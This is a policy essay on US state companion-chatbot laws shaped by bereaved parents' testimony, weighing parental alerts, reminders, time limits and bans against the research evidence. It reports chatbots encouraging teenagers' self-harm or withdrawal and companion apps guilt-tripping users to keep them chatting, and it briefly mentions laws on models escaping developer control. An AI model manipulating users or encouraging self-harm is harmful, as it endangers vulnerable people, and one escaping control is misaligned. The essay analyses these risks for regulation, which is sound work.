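The case against alerting parents starts with children whose parents are the danger. A girl who tells a chatbot that her father hits her could be in more danger if the company alerts him. A gay boy may have good reason to think that his parents would throw him out if they found out. Many more teenagers might stop confiding in chatbots if they expected the company to alert their parents. The evidence for this is indirect, but it fits what teenagers say. If they talk to a chatbot because it can't form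 an opinion of them, alerting a parent, who can, would remove their reason for talking to it.

Telling families can protect some children and put others at risk, and the company usually can't know which child it is dealing with. Bereaved parents have testified about children who would have been safer if someone had told their families, but children who stayed safe because nobody told their families are unlikely to appear at a hearing.

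Encode supported SB 1119 when the bill required companies to alert a linked parent within 12 hours if a child was at substantial risk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has raised stronger objections to parental control in its criticism of the CHATBOT Act.

The June 2026 text of SB 1119 offered children a different protection, advance notice of the rules. Companies would have had to tell children with linked accounts, in language suited to their age, that a parent might hear about signs of danger. They would also have had to tell the parent promptly if the child turned off a parental control. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) mentions no exception for children whom notifying a parent could endanger. Adam's Law, as Newsom signed it, has that exception and lets a company connect the child to a crisis line instead. The committee's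 summary of the groups' letters includes no request for the exception, though it doesn't specify what Encode wanted to strengthen.

The exception will be hard to apply, because a company would mostly know about an abusive parent from what the child had told the chatbot. A child who never mentioned the abuse would get no protection. Linked accounts are a partial safeguard, since on ChatGPT a frightened child can refuse the parent's invitation, unless the parent is standing over them. But a child who is hiding suicidal thoughts from loving parents can refuse too. One way to help both children would be to let them name another adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, to get the alert instead of the parent.

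Washington took a different approach in HB 2225, which Governor Bob Ferguson signed on 24 March 2026. Its protections for minors include bans on sexually explicit content and on manipulative techniques such as mimicking a romantic partner. BillTrack50's *WA HB2225* (2026), a summary of the law, lists no duty to tell parents anything. This approach suits teenagers who want design limits without monitoring. It would leave a parent in Montoya's position as uninformed as she was, though the chatbot would probably behave better.

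### How many teenagers have testified

By a rough count from press reports and official records, no teenager has testified about chatbots at the same hearing as a bereaved parent. Five bereaved parents have testified on chatbot bills or at chatbot hearings: Garcia, both of Adam Raine's parents, Montoya and Lori Schott. Jane Doe spoke for her son, who is alive but was in residential treatment.

Perhaps four or five teenagers have testified about chatbots, all of them in Washington state. Jackson Munko, a student from Kirkland, told a House committee on 14 January 2026 that he had watched people he loved struggle with self-harm. He said it was "so incredibly dangerous" for someone who is struggling to always have access to a chatbot that might make their thoughts worse. On 20 February, several high-school students supported the Senate's version of the bill, according to Citizen Portal's *Washington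 committee hears experts and students on bill* (2026), an AI-written summary that may contain mistakes. The count probably misses students elsewhere who spoke briefly during public comment, because reporters rarely name them.

Even Munko testified as someone worried about others. No teenager in these records described using a companion chatbot for support, whether it had helped or harmed them. The governor's office in Washington State also argued from a parent's point of view. Sanford (2026), in *Washington state lawmakers look to protect minors from AI chatbots*, reports that Ferguson's adviser told legislators the governor had read about teenage suicides and talked about his own children when discussing AI.

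The students at the February hearing wanted the bill to pass with a narrow exemption for classroom tools that don't act as companions. The Washington State Legislature included one in the enacted text, the closest match between what teenagers asked for at a hearing and what became law. The students can't take sole credit, since the state's parent-teacher association asked for the same thing and the House had already passed its own version of the bill by then.

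Legislators might have written some rules differently if they had heard from users. A law that takes a chatbot away from teenagers could require the company to phase it out and offer a route to human help. Age-check rules could require at least one option without a face scan. Before requiring reminders, a state could ask a few hundred teenagers whether they read them.

A public hearing is a poor place to ask a 15-year-old about a mental-health crisis, since the video may stay online for the rest of their life. Fischer and colleagues suggest teen advisory councils, design sessions and large online consultations as well as more testimony, with pay and safeguards for participants. Harrison founded one of the youth coalitions the article recommends, so she has an interest in the idea, but Canada has already tried it with a national youth assembly on AI, Gen(Z)AI. Hayes drew on the assembly for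 a policy brief on conversational AI. Legislators could use the same method to ask about parental notice, which would let teenagers who are afraid of their parents answer anonymously.

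## Whether testimony makes rules better

The legislators who wrote the chatbot laws heard from a few bereaved parents and from almost no teenagers who use chatbots. To judge whether the parents' testimony improved the rules, it helps to have questions with answers that anyone can check:

- Does the rule cover the products children actually use?
- Does it deal with the failures that the transcripts show?
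- Is there evidence that the measure works?
- Can someone outside the company enforce it?
- Does it do serious harm to people it wasn't aimed at?

California's record partly answers the first and fourth questions. Senator Padilla used Adam Raine's case to argue that SB 243 should continue to cover ChatGPT, and Adam's Law has weaker enforcement than the families wanted. Answering the others requires research into the measures themselves and into how earlier laws that began with one family's loss turned out.

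### Why a vivid harm changes laws

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, vivid harm that moves an issue up the agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared the political response to hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The response depended heavily on whether an organised group was ready to use the disaster. An established community of scientists and engineers brought proposals to Congress on earthquakes, but there was no comparable community for hurricanes, and the debate after them was mostly about relief. Birkland later found that most of the ideas Congress took up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 were not new.

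On this account, a tragedy affects when legislators act, while existing proposals largely determine what they do. That fits California, where Padilla had introduced SB 243 before Adam died and the ban on simulated romance followed requests to borrow from a New York bill. The chatbot deaths differ from the disasters Birkland studied in how they became public. Nobody outside Sewell Setzer's circle could react to his death until his mother sued eight months later, so the focusing event was a legal complaint, which gives one side's version of events.

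The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein are more worried about this process. Their article *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) starts from the finding that people judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of an example. Each retelling makes the danger seem more likely, so more people talk about it, and those with doubts keep quiet. One of their main cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on a chemical dump. A campaign led by Lois Gibbs, a mother who lived there, helped bring about the federal law on cleaning up toxic sites. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the evidence of harm to residents never matched the alarm.

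Ambrose, the ITIF analyst, makes a similar charge when she warns legislators against "moral panic" about chatbots. The same few children do come up in hearing after hearing. But people can also retell stories about a real danger, and new evidence has appeared in the meantime, including a survey of thousands of teenagers.

Stories may not sway legislators as much as people assume. Ross Brownson and colleagues (2011) randomly gave state policymakers one of several briefs on breast-cancer screening. Legislators said they were most likely to use a version based on data, while their staff preferred one based on a story. Both groups wanted figures for their own state. The study measured intentions rather than votes, and a written brief is much weaker than a mother testifying in person. Still, it suggests that a family's story is more persuasive when backed by local figures, which Common Sense Media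 and others have been supplying.

### Megan's Law and the drinking age

In July 1994 a neighbour with previous convictions for sexual offences killed Megan Kanka, aged seven, in New Jersey. Her parents said they would have protected her if they had known about his record. Within about three months the state passed a law requiring officials to notify communities about released sex offenders, and the rest of the country followed.

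Zgoba, Witt and colleagues (2008) found in *Megan's Law* that the law had no demonstrated effect on sexual offences in New Jersey. They compared the decade before the law with the decade after, county by county, and examined the records of 550 offenders released between 1990 and 2000. The rate of sexual offences had been falling since 1985. According to a summary by the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, the rate fell fastest before 1994 and slowest after 1995. The law didn't reduce rearrests for sexual offences either.

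New Jersey's registration scheme cost $555,565 to start in 1995, according to a summary published by the Oregon Legislature. By 2006 it cost about $3.9 million a year in the 15 of 21 counties that supplied data. The scheme did have one benefit, CBS News reported, because registration made it easier to find offenders once someone had accused them.

A single-state study based on arrests can miss unreported offences. But *The effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification* (Zgoba and Mitchell, 2023) reached the same conclusion from 18 studies covering 474,640 people. It found that the policies had "no effect on recidivism", as quoted in *New Study Finds Registries are Ineffective*, a post by ACSOL, which campaigns against registries. Legislators had acted well before this review. In 2007 and 2008 alone, 44 states considered 1,500 bills on sex offenders and passed 275, according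 to *Chapter 8* from the SMART Office, the Justice Department office that deals with sex-offender policy.

The campaign against drunk driving also began with a bereaved mother. In 1980 a drunk driver killed Candace Lightner's 13-year-old daughter, Cari, in California, and Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving. The group pressed for a national drinking age of 21. In 1984 Congress told states to adopt that age or lose part of their federal highway money, and by 1988 they all had.

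The US road-safety agency estimates that minimum drinking ages saved 31,959 lives between 1975 and 2017. A 2001 review by Ruth Shults and colleagues for a federal task force on preventive health found that raising the drinking age typically cut crashes in the affected age group by about 16%. Jeffrey Miron and Elina Tetelbaum (2009) objected that the benefit came mainly from states that had raised the age before Congress pushed them to. If so, the national law that mothers campaigned for deserves less credit than raising the drinking age does.

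These two laws differed in the evidence available beforehand, not in the strength of the parents' stories. Many states had lowered their drinking age in the early 1970s and several had raised it again, so by 1984 researchers had measured how crashes changed. Nobody had comparable evidence for community notification when New Jersey adopted it.

Megan's Law fit the case that inspired it more closely than the drinking age of 21 did. The man who killed Cari Lightner was in his forties and had previous drunk-driving arrests, so a drinking age of 21 would not have stopped him. A rule can save thousands of lives even if it fits the tragedy behind it badly, and an exact fit doesn't guarantee that a rule will do anything. For companion chatbots, whether a rule fits the transcripts therefore matters less than it seems to, and evidence that the rule works matters more.

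### How far the research shows cause

The best trials have tested adults, mostly for a few minutes a day. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people aged 18 to 72 either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Chatting made no significant difference to loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants who most wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported that it affected their relationships more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot four weeks after the trial.

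A larger experiment tested friendliness, the design feature that the families blame most. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal calculations to make it more or less friendly by degrees. The warmest versions joked, claimed feelings and showed an interest in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 others had a single conversation.

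At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. But people with the warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and more of them wanted AI companionship in future. A month of daily use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. The effect on attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so a law against only the most extreme behaviour would miss it. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is good evidence that design causes attachment, but it doesn't show that attachment leads to breakdown or suicide.

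*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study by MIT and OpenAI of 981 adults using ChatGPT. Those who spent longer on it each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on the chatbot more. But the researchers randomised whether people typed or spoke and what they talked about, not how long they spent, so lonely people may simply have used it for longer. There was also no comparison group without a chatbot, so the cause of the small fall in loneliness across the whole sample is unknown.

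The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed heavily engaged had lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person statistically accounted for most of the link. The effect through each pathway was small, at 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations. Because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, the study can't show whether chatbot use reduces time with friends or people with fewer friends turn to chatbots.

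The evidence on teenagers is thinner. Nagata, Hur and colleagues reviewed it in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2026) and found mostly one-off surveys. One study that followed Chinese adolescents over time found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health. The reviewers conclude that current evidence doesn't suggest that AI use directly causes suicide.

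The same review cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. These answers are self-reported and could include clumsy replies. Even if most were mistaken, the rest would mean that the families' transcripts weren't isolated cases. In another study the review covers, 90% of companion and emotional-support chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to withdraw from other people, much as Matthew Raine says ChatGPT did with Adam.

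There is also some evidence that companion chatbots help suicidal users. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% of them said, without being asked directly, that it had stopped them thinking about suicide. A survey like this can't include people who died, so it can't detect fatal harm. News reports have the opposite bias. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press coverage, warns that descriptions of dependence by journalists and relatives are interpretations, not measurements.

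Together, the studies suggest that companion-style design probably increases attachment and that heavy use plausibly makes some lonely people lonelier. It is unknown whether chatbots raise the number of suicides. Regulators can act to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child's suicide without knowing this, but they need evidence to choose between the measures.

### Grading the provisions

The grades below rest on evidence that a measure reduces harm, not on how sensible it sounds.

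| Provision | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on human-like, relationship-seeking design | Best supported | Randomised evidence that design affects attachment, though only in adults |
| Crisis referral | Promising | A direct link gets some reluctant people to a helpline; little research inside chatbots |
| Time limits | Weak | Heavier users do worse, but a cap may not help them |
| Reminders that the chatbot isn't human | Weak, with some risk | Telling people at the start may matter; repeating it is unproven |
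| Age assurance | Unproven | Other rules depend on it, and children get round it |
| Parental notice | Untested | Plausible for some children and dangerous for others |
| Bans for minors | Untested as protection | Signs of short-term distress among existing users |

The case for limiting human-like design comes mainly from Kirk and colleagues. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six leading companion apps used guilt or hints of what users would miss to try to stop them from saying goodbye, which kept people chatting longer. A narrower rule against these tactics is easy to test and would take very little away from users. The objection to broader limits is that people like warm chatbots, but in the trial much of that appeal wore off within a month.

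Among these rules, crisis referral has the best research from outside AI. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) ran a trial on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline with people aged 16 and over who had severe suicidal thoughts and said they were unlikely to contact it. Half got standard advice, and the rest got a message tailored to their reason for holding back, most often a belief that their problems weren't serious enough. Of those who finished, 35.7% clicked through to the helpline after the standard advice and 33.1% after the tailored message, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

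Usually fewer than one in ten people who take the site's self-test go on to the contact page. The rate was much higher in both groups of the trial, perhaps because everyone had to choose between a button marked "helpline" and one marked "exit". The comparison is rough, since the participants were volunteers and over a third dropped out. If every dropout is counted as a refusal, 22% clicked "helpline". The result still suggests that chatbot companies should spend less effort on the wording of a referral and more on making the connection immediate, as Adam's Law allows them to do with the 988 crisis line.

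Reaching a helpline appears to do some good. *Mental Health Smartphone Apps*, an older review, reports that suicidal callers became less suicidal and less hopeless, though they may have improved anyway, because people tend to call at their worst moment. In an American study of 376 callers, 44% of those the line referred went on to use mental health care, according to *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) note in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* that research on how AI chatbots should handle a crisis remains limited. Even with the best referral in the Dutch trial, about two-thirds of those who finished left without contacting anyone. For most users, then, the chatbot's behavior after giving the number matters more than the number itself, and Oregon's law is one of the few that address it.

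Time limits are based on the link between heavy use and poor outcomes, but the studies provide little evidence about where to set them. In the MIT and OpenAI experiment, participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. Adam's Law limits children to two hours a day by default, more than four times the heaviest user's average. A cap might help at any level or not at all, and it would also apply to a 17-year-old revising for an exam unless a parent lifted it.

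Most of the evidence on telling users that a chatbot is AI concerns the first disclosure. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people told a chatbot more about themselves, and found it more supportive, when they thought it was a person. So disclosure at the start probably makes some people more guarded. That doesn't mean someone who already knows needs a reminder every three hours. According to a legal paper quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, companion users often know, when they stop to think, that they aren't talking to a person, but respond emotionally anyway.

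Repeated reminders may also hurt. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study how people use chatbots. They argue that telling an isolated person that their confidant isn't real could deepen their distress. According to Michigan State University (2026), they want researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and what wording works best. Laestadius told The Independent that it also matters when to pause the reminders. The paper doesn't report a trial, so the possible harm is as unproven as the benefit. The worst moment for a reminder would be during a crisis, and a legislature could easily write an exception for that.

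Nobody has tested chatbots that notify parents. The nearest precedent is software that scans American pupils' school accounts for signs of suicide risk and alerts staff. In 2023, researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, found little evidence about its accuracy or effects. Megan's Law is also a reason for caution, because it came from parents who believed that knowing about a neighbour's old conviction would have saved their child. But a neighbour can do little with that knowledge, whereas a parent who learns that a child is suicidal tonight can stay with them.

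Most of the other rules for children depend on age assurance, which protects nobody by itself. Nagata and colleagues conclude that regulation should go beyond age restrictions because children can get around the checks. Rules that protect every user, such as crisis protocols and design limits, still work when an age check fails.

The reasoning behind bans is the most direct, since a child who never opens a companion app can't come to depend on it. No study has yet compared children's health before and after a ban. The closest evidence concerns people who already had a companion and lost it. In *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), Do, Yuan and colleagues collected 30 cases where a company shut down, restricted or altered an AI companion, including Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s. For 19 of them, they analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change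 to 14 days after.

On average, the odds that a post contained suicidal language rose by 11.5%, with a plausible range from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%. Signs of anxiety and stress rose too. The rise in suicidal language was about 46% bigger when the change took away something the relationship depended on. Signs of loneliness rose by 49% more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old chats.

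The software behind these numbers learned to detect suicidal language from a forum for suicidal people, and users arguing about a ban that followed a child's suicide will use some of the same words. The posts aren't diagnoses, and two weeks is a short time. Do and colleagues also can't count the children who never started because of a ban. Their findings support giving existing users notice and practical help, which some of the teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* wanted, more than they support rejecting a ban. In an earlier experiment that Do and colleagues cite, a warning before the end of an AI relationship reduced the sense of loss.

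Legislators could cheaply learn much more because states have chosen different rules. Washington, for example, requires reminders every hour and New York every three hours. Researchers could compare crisis calls or chat lengths across states if companies supplied the data. But California dropped its plan to let researchers apply for audit data, so it may have to wait years to learn whether its law worked, as New Jersey did for 14 years.

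### Rules written without the families

Australia and China regulated companion chatbots without a public campaign by bereaved parents like the one in the United States. The comparison is imperfect because officials in both countries could read about Sewell and Adam in the news.

In Australia, industry associations draft online safety codes, and the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registers them if they are strong enough. In September 2025 the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, registered codes that cover AI companions. Since March 2026, services that can produce sexual, self-harm, suicide or eating-disorder material have had to check users' ages and keep that material from children. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million. Inman Grant said schools had told her office about children of ten and eleven spending hours a day with AI companions. These accounts reached the regulator through teachers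 and school nurses rather than hearings.

The Australian codes are strong on enforcement, because the regulator can demand information and seek large penalties without a family having to sue. They are weaker on the failures in the transcripts, because they restrict types of content, while most of what the American families complain about is their children's relationships with the chatbots. A chatbot could tell a lonely boy that it understood him better than his brother did, and keep him talking until three in the morning, without producing anything the codes restrict.

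In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like AI services that come much closer to the families' demands. Companies would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, let them leave easily, and avoid designs that encourage dependence or manipulate emotions. If a user spoke of suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Children would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services. The draft would also protect elderly users, whom the American campaign hardly mentions.

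Regulators can address emotional dependence without testimony from parents, as the Chinese draft does. But the draft has drawbacks. It requires companies to assess users' emotional states to spot dependence, and it bars content that endangers national security. An American legislature couldn't copy all of that and wouldn't want to. The draft also rests on no better evidence than the American laws, since nobody had tested its two-hour threshold either.

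China's example suggests that a regulator can address relationships without testimony if it has wide powers and doesn't need to persuade legislators or defend a speech restriction in court. The Australian codes alone would suggest that testimony is what draws attention to relationships. Testimony probably matters more in the United States, where both obstacles exist.

### What the parents saw first, and where they were mistaken

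Experts had already recognized the general danger. In 2025, before any of the parents had spoken to Congress, the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory on AI and adolescents that called for healthy boundaries with simulated relationships. The families added detail about long use. The trials described above lasted three or four weeks, at roughly five to ten minutes a day. The transcripts cover months of use by a child in distress, conditions that no ethics board would approve for an experiment.

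The transcripts also showed that a chatbot can carry out the standard safety measure and still fail to protect the user. A test that checks only whether a chatbot gives out a helpline number would have passed ChatGPT every time it referred Adam to help. Together with the Dutch finding that most reluctant people don't follow the link, this makes the strongest case for any rule change in the debate, which is to regulate what happens after the referral.

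The families were also right that people use general-purpose chatbots for companionship. In the British sample, a third of adults had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used products designed for companionship. Adam's parents had made the same point with one case months before the survey appeared.

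Testimony has been less reliable about remedies. Garcia stressed that no bot had told Sewell it was a machine, but repeated disclosure is among the measures with the least evidence behind them. She reasonably believes a suicide protocol might have saved him, but the evidence supports only a modest effect. The families also couldn't say how parental notice would work in homes where a parent is the danger.

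The other weak point in the families' case is memory. Adam's Law turns it off by default, but there is little evidence so far to support this. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a model that could see their earlier chats, and this made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. The study lasted four weeks and involved adults, so it doesn't settle the question for a teenager over a year, and Garcia's objection was partly about privacy.

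Bereaved parents can't be expected to know which safeguard works. Mothers Against Drunk Driving could rely on existing research into how the drinking age affected crashes. The chatbot families went to legislators before there was comparable research on chatbot safeguards. Legislators who couldn't wait for it could still have required companies to test reminders, alerts and time limits against each other and publish the results.

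## Less visible AI risks and the people the testimony leaves out

Nearly every parent who has testified about a chatbot had a child under 18 and at least some record of what the chatbot told that child. Many other people have a stake in the rules, and most lack one or both. The absence of some of these people from the testimony has left gaps in the laws, most visibly for adults.

### Protection that ends at 18

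Adult users, such as Jonathan Gavalas in the suit against Google, appear often in the lawsuits but hardly ever at hearings. All twelve state companion laws protect them too, with notices that the chatbot is an AI and with crisis referrals. In their August tracker, Gluck and Fryc mark seven of the twelve as requiring repeated notices for everyone. California, Hawaii, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require them only for minors. Most limits on how a chatbot may behave also apply only to minors.

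California shows how much changes on an eighteenth birthday. From July 2027, when most of Adam's Law starts, SB 243 and Adam's Law together will give two users of the same chatbot very different protection:

| Situation | A 17-year-old | An 18-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| The user mentions suicide | Referral to a crisis service | Referral to a crisis service |
| The operator finds an imminent threat | Notice to a linked parent, or a direct connection to a helpline | No further duty |
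| The chatbot simulates romance or flatters excessively | Reasonable measures to prevent it | No rule |
| The user talks for hours | One hour a session and two a day, unless a parent changes it | No limit |
| The user seriously self-harms | The operator keeps the relevant chats | No rule |

Adults have a stronger claim than children to choose whom or what they talk to, and American courts protect that choice, so a general ban on warm chatbots would probably fail. But the best evidence for limiting relationship-seeking design comes from trials that included only adults. Legislators have applied this evidence to children and mostly left adults out of the rules.

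Some limits would still suit adults, such as a ban on guilt-tripping users who say goodbye or Oregon's requirement to do more after a crisis referral.

A bill in Congress makes the same distinction between minors and adults. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that Senators Hawley and Durbin introduced it on 16 November to keep companies from forcing cases over online harm to minors into arbitration. The bill would address Jane Doe's complaint about the contract her son supposedly accepted, but an adult who accepted the same contract would still be bound by it.

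### Families who can't bring a case

Campaigning takes time, confidence and a willingness to let strangers read a dead child's messages. Megan Garcia is a lawyer, but a parent who works nights, speaks little English or fears the immigration authorities is much less likely to testify. The federal government counted about 340,000 American children in foster care in late 2023, and it is often unclear who would notice such a child's chats, let alone sue over them.

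Parental alerts don't help a child who has no parent to link an account to. The default settings in Adam's Law would help more. They limit how long children can use chatbots and turn off notifications unless a parent changes them, so a child whose parents aren't involved would keep those protections if the company knew the child's age. People who work with children in care might therefore have asked legislators for stronger defaults, whereas the bereaved parents asked for alerts.

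Matthew and Maria Raine got into Adam's phone, and the police analysed Juliana Montoya's, but other families have no such evidence. When a phone stays locked or a child has deleted the account, the family may never suspect a chatbot. Nobody knows how many such deaths there are. The missing records could also include conversations in which a chatbot tried hard to get someone help.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's National Violent Death Reporting System already compiles what coroners and police learn about suicides in every state. If investigators routinely recorded whether the person had confided in a chatbot, researchers would no longer depend on families who happened to check.

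A teenager who slowly comes to depend on a chatbot, and sees friends a little less each month, has no single event to describe to a committee. In the year-long study of Character.AI users, the links between heavy use, time with other people and well-being were small. Heavy use may do no harm of this kind, but a small harm to each of millions of users could add up to more than the harm in all the lawsuits.

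Companies often speak for the people who benefit from companion chatbots. That may hurt these users' case, because a legislator can easily discount a lonely widow's experience when a lobbyist describes it. A user who testified in person that Replika had ended their suicidal thoughts would be harder to dismiss.

### The named victim and the statistic

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that Americans would flood the post office with coins for a six-year-old girl who needed an operation, but would hardly react to news that a lack of hospital funding would cause a few more deaths. Psychologists call this the identifiable-victim effect, in which people are more willing to help one known person than a larger number of unknown ones.

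The best-known experiment is by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007). They paid people $5 to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of it to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so adding the statistics seemed to weaken the story's effect.

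Later studies have found a much weaker effect or none. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) combined 41 tests and found an average correlation of 0.05, which is very small, though it was larger for a photograph of a single poor child. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) repeated the Rokia experiment with 1,004 people and found no effect, though the donations were hypothetical, which may have affected the result. They also reanalysed the earlier studies and found signs that journals had mostly published the positive results.

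The popular idea that legislators can't resist a single sad story has weaker support in psychology than its fame suggests. Identified victims may have a more practical advantage in a legislature. Hearings need witnesses, sponsors need a reason to advance a bill this year, and reporters need someone to interview. A bereaved parent meets all of these needs, even if legislators feel no more sympathy for one child than for a thousand.

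### Harms with nobody to testify

Software can discriminate against people without their knowing it. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It scored patients' health by predicting how much their care would cost. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program scored Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Patients who were passed over knew only that they hadn't been called, and researchers found the bias only by comparing thousands of records.

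AI misuse produces victims, but someone who loses their savings to a scam seldom learns whether AI wrote the messages. Loss of control occurs when an advanced system acts against its developer's wishes and people can't correct it. The purpose of a law on loss of control or AI-assisted attacks is to ensure there is never a victim.

Frontier laws, which cover the most capable AI models, deal with this by defining the harm in advance. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says Illinois's SB 315 covers mass casualties or property damage that a model contributes to by helping with weapons, attacking autonomously or escaping its developer's control. According to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, the threshold in such laws is more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Chatbot deaths would never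 reach it because they happen one at a time. Neither kind of law would have helped the patients in Obermeyer's study.

### Have chatbots crowded out other AI laws?

State legislators gave chatbots and frontier models about equal attention in 2025. Chatbots account for 3.8% of the AI bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025*, and frontier models for 2.9%. Automated decisions and other high-risk uses, the category that includes most anti-discrimination bills, account for 11.7%.

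California and New York each enacted both kinds of law that year. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act is similar, partly because Governor Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53 before she signed it in December 2025.

Babwah Brennen's (2026) count in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* shows that the subjects then diverged. His chatbot total is higher than other counts because it includes laws similar to companion chatbot laws.

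| Subject | 2025 | January to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | Laws in California and New York | More than 100 bills; 14 laws |
| Frontier safety | Laws in California and New York | Bills in at least six states; one law, in Illinois |
| Broad protection against algorithmic discrimination | Colorado's 2024 law waiting to take effect | "Near total collapse"; Colorado cut its law back |

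By 1 July 2026 the states had enacted 109 AI laws, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Without the chatbot laws, the total fell from about 120 to 95. This drop is consistent with chatbot bills crowding out other AI laws. So is what happened in Nebraska, where legislators introduced both kinds of bill and passed only the one on chatbots.

Other states provide evidence against crowding out. Among those with new chatbot laws, Iowa and Washington also restricted health insurers' use of AI, and Connecticut and Nebraska limited AI-driven pricing. Connecticut also protected whistleblowers at frontier developers. Utah introduced separate bills on catastrophic risks and chatbots but passed neither. Chatbot bills may still have displaced other work, since active legislatures might otherwise have done more, but these examples are hard to reconcile with legislatures having a fixed amount of attention.

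Frontier AI bills also have problems unrelated to children. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) describes how SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. Companies narrowed California's chatbot bills in much the same way, despite testimony from bereaved parents.

There is a little evidence that concern for children's safety has drawn attention away from other AI risks in Congress. Mollenkamp writes that the Senate's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism has spent much of this Congress on harms to children online. Its remit includes terrorism, so it could have spent some of that time on whether AI helps people build weapons. But other committees can take up that question, and some senators already have.

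### What the survey experiments tested

The closest experimental evidence concerns the reverse worry, that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harms AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms, such as bias, or its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about present harms.

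If reading about speculative harms doesn't reduce people's concern about present ones, reading about present harms may not reduce concern about speculative ones. But nobody in these experiments read about a child who had died, and a vivid present harm might hold attention more than a speculative one does. The experiments also measured individuals' opinions, whereas crowding out is mostly about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments don't show what happens to regulators' agendas, funding and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can hide documented harms.

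*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT may have caused both the hype around AI and the talk of extinction that critics blame for it. Similarly, something in Washington could have caused both chatbot laws and the decline of discrimination laws.

### An exception for children

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) examines the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a spending bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a compromise but then abandoned it, saying it could let technology companies continue to exploit children and others. Concern for children therefore helped protect state AI laws in general, including those on discrimination and catastrophic risk.

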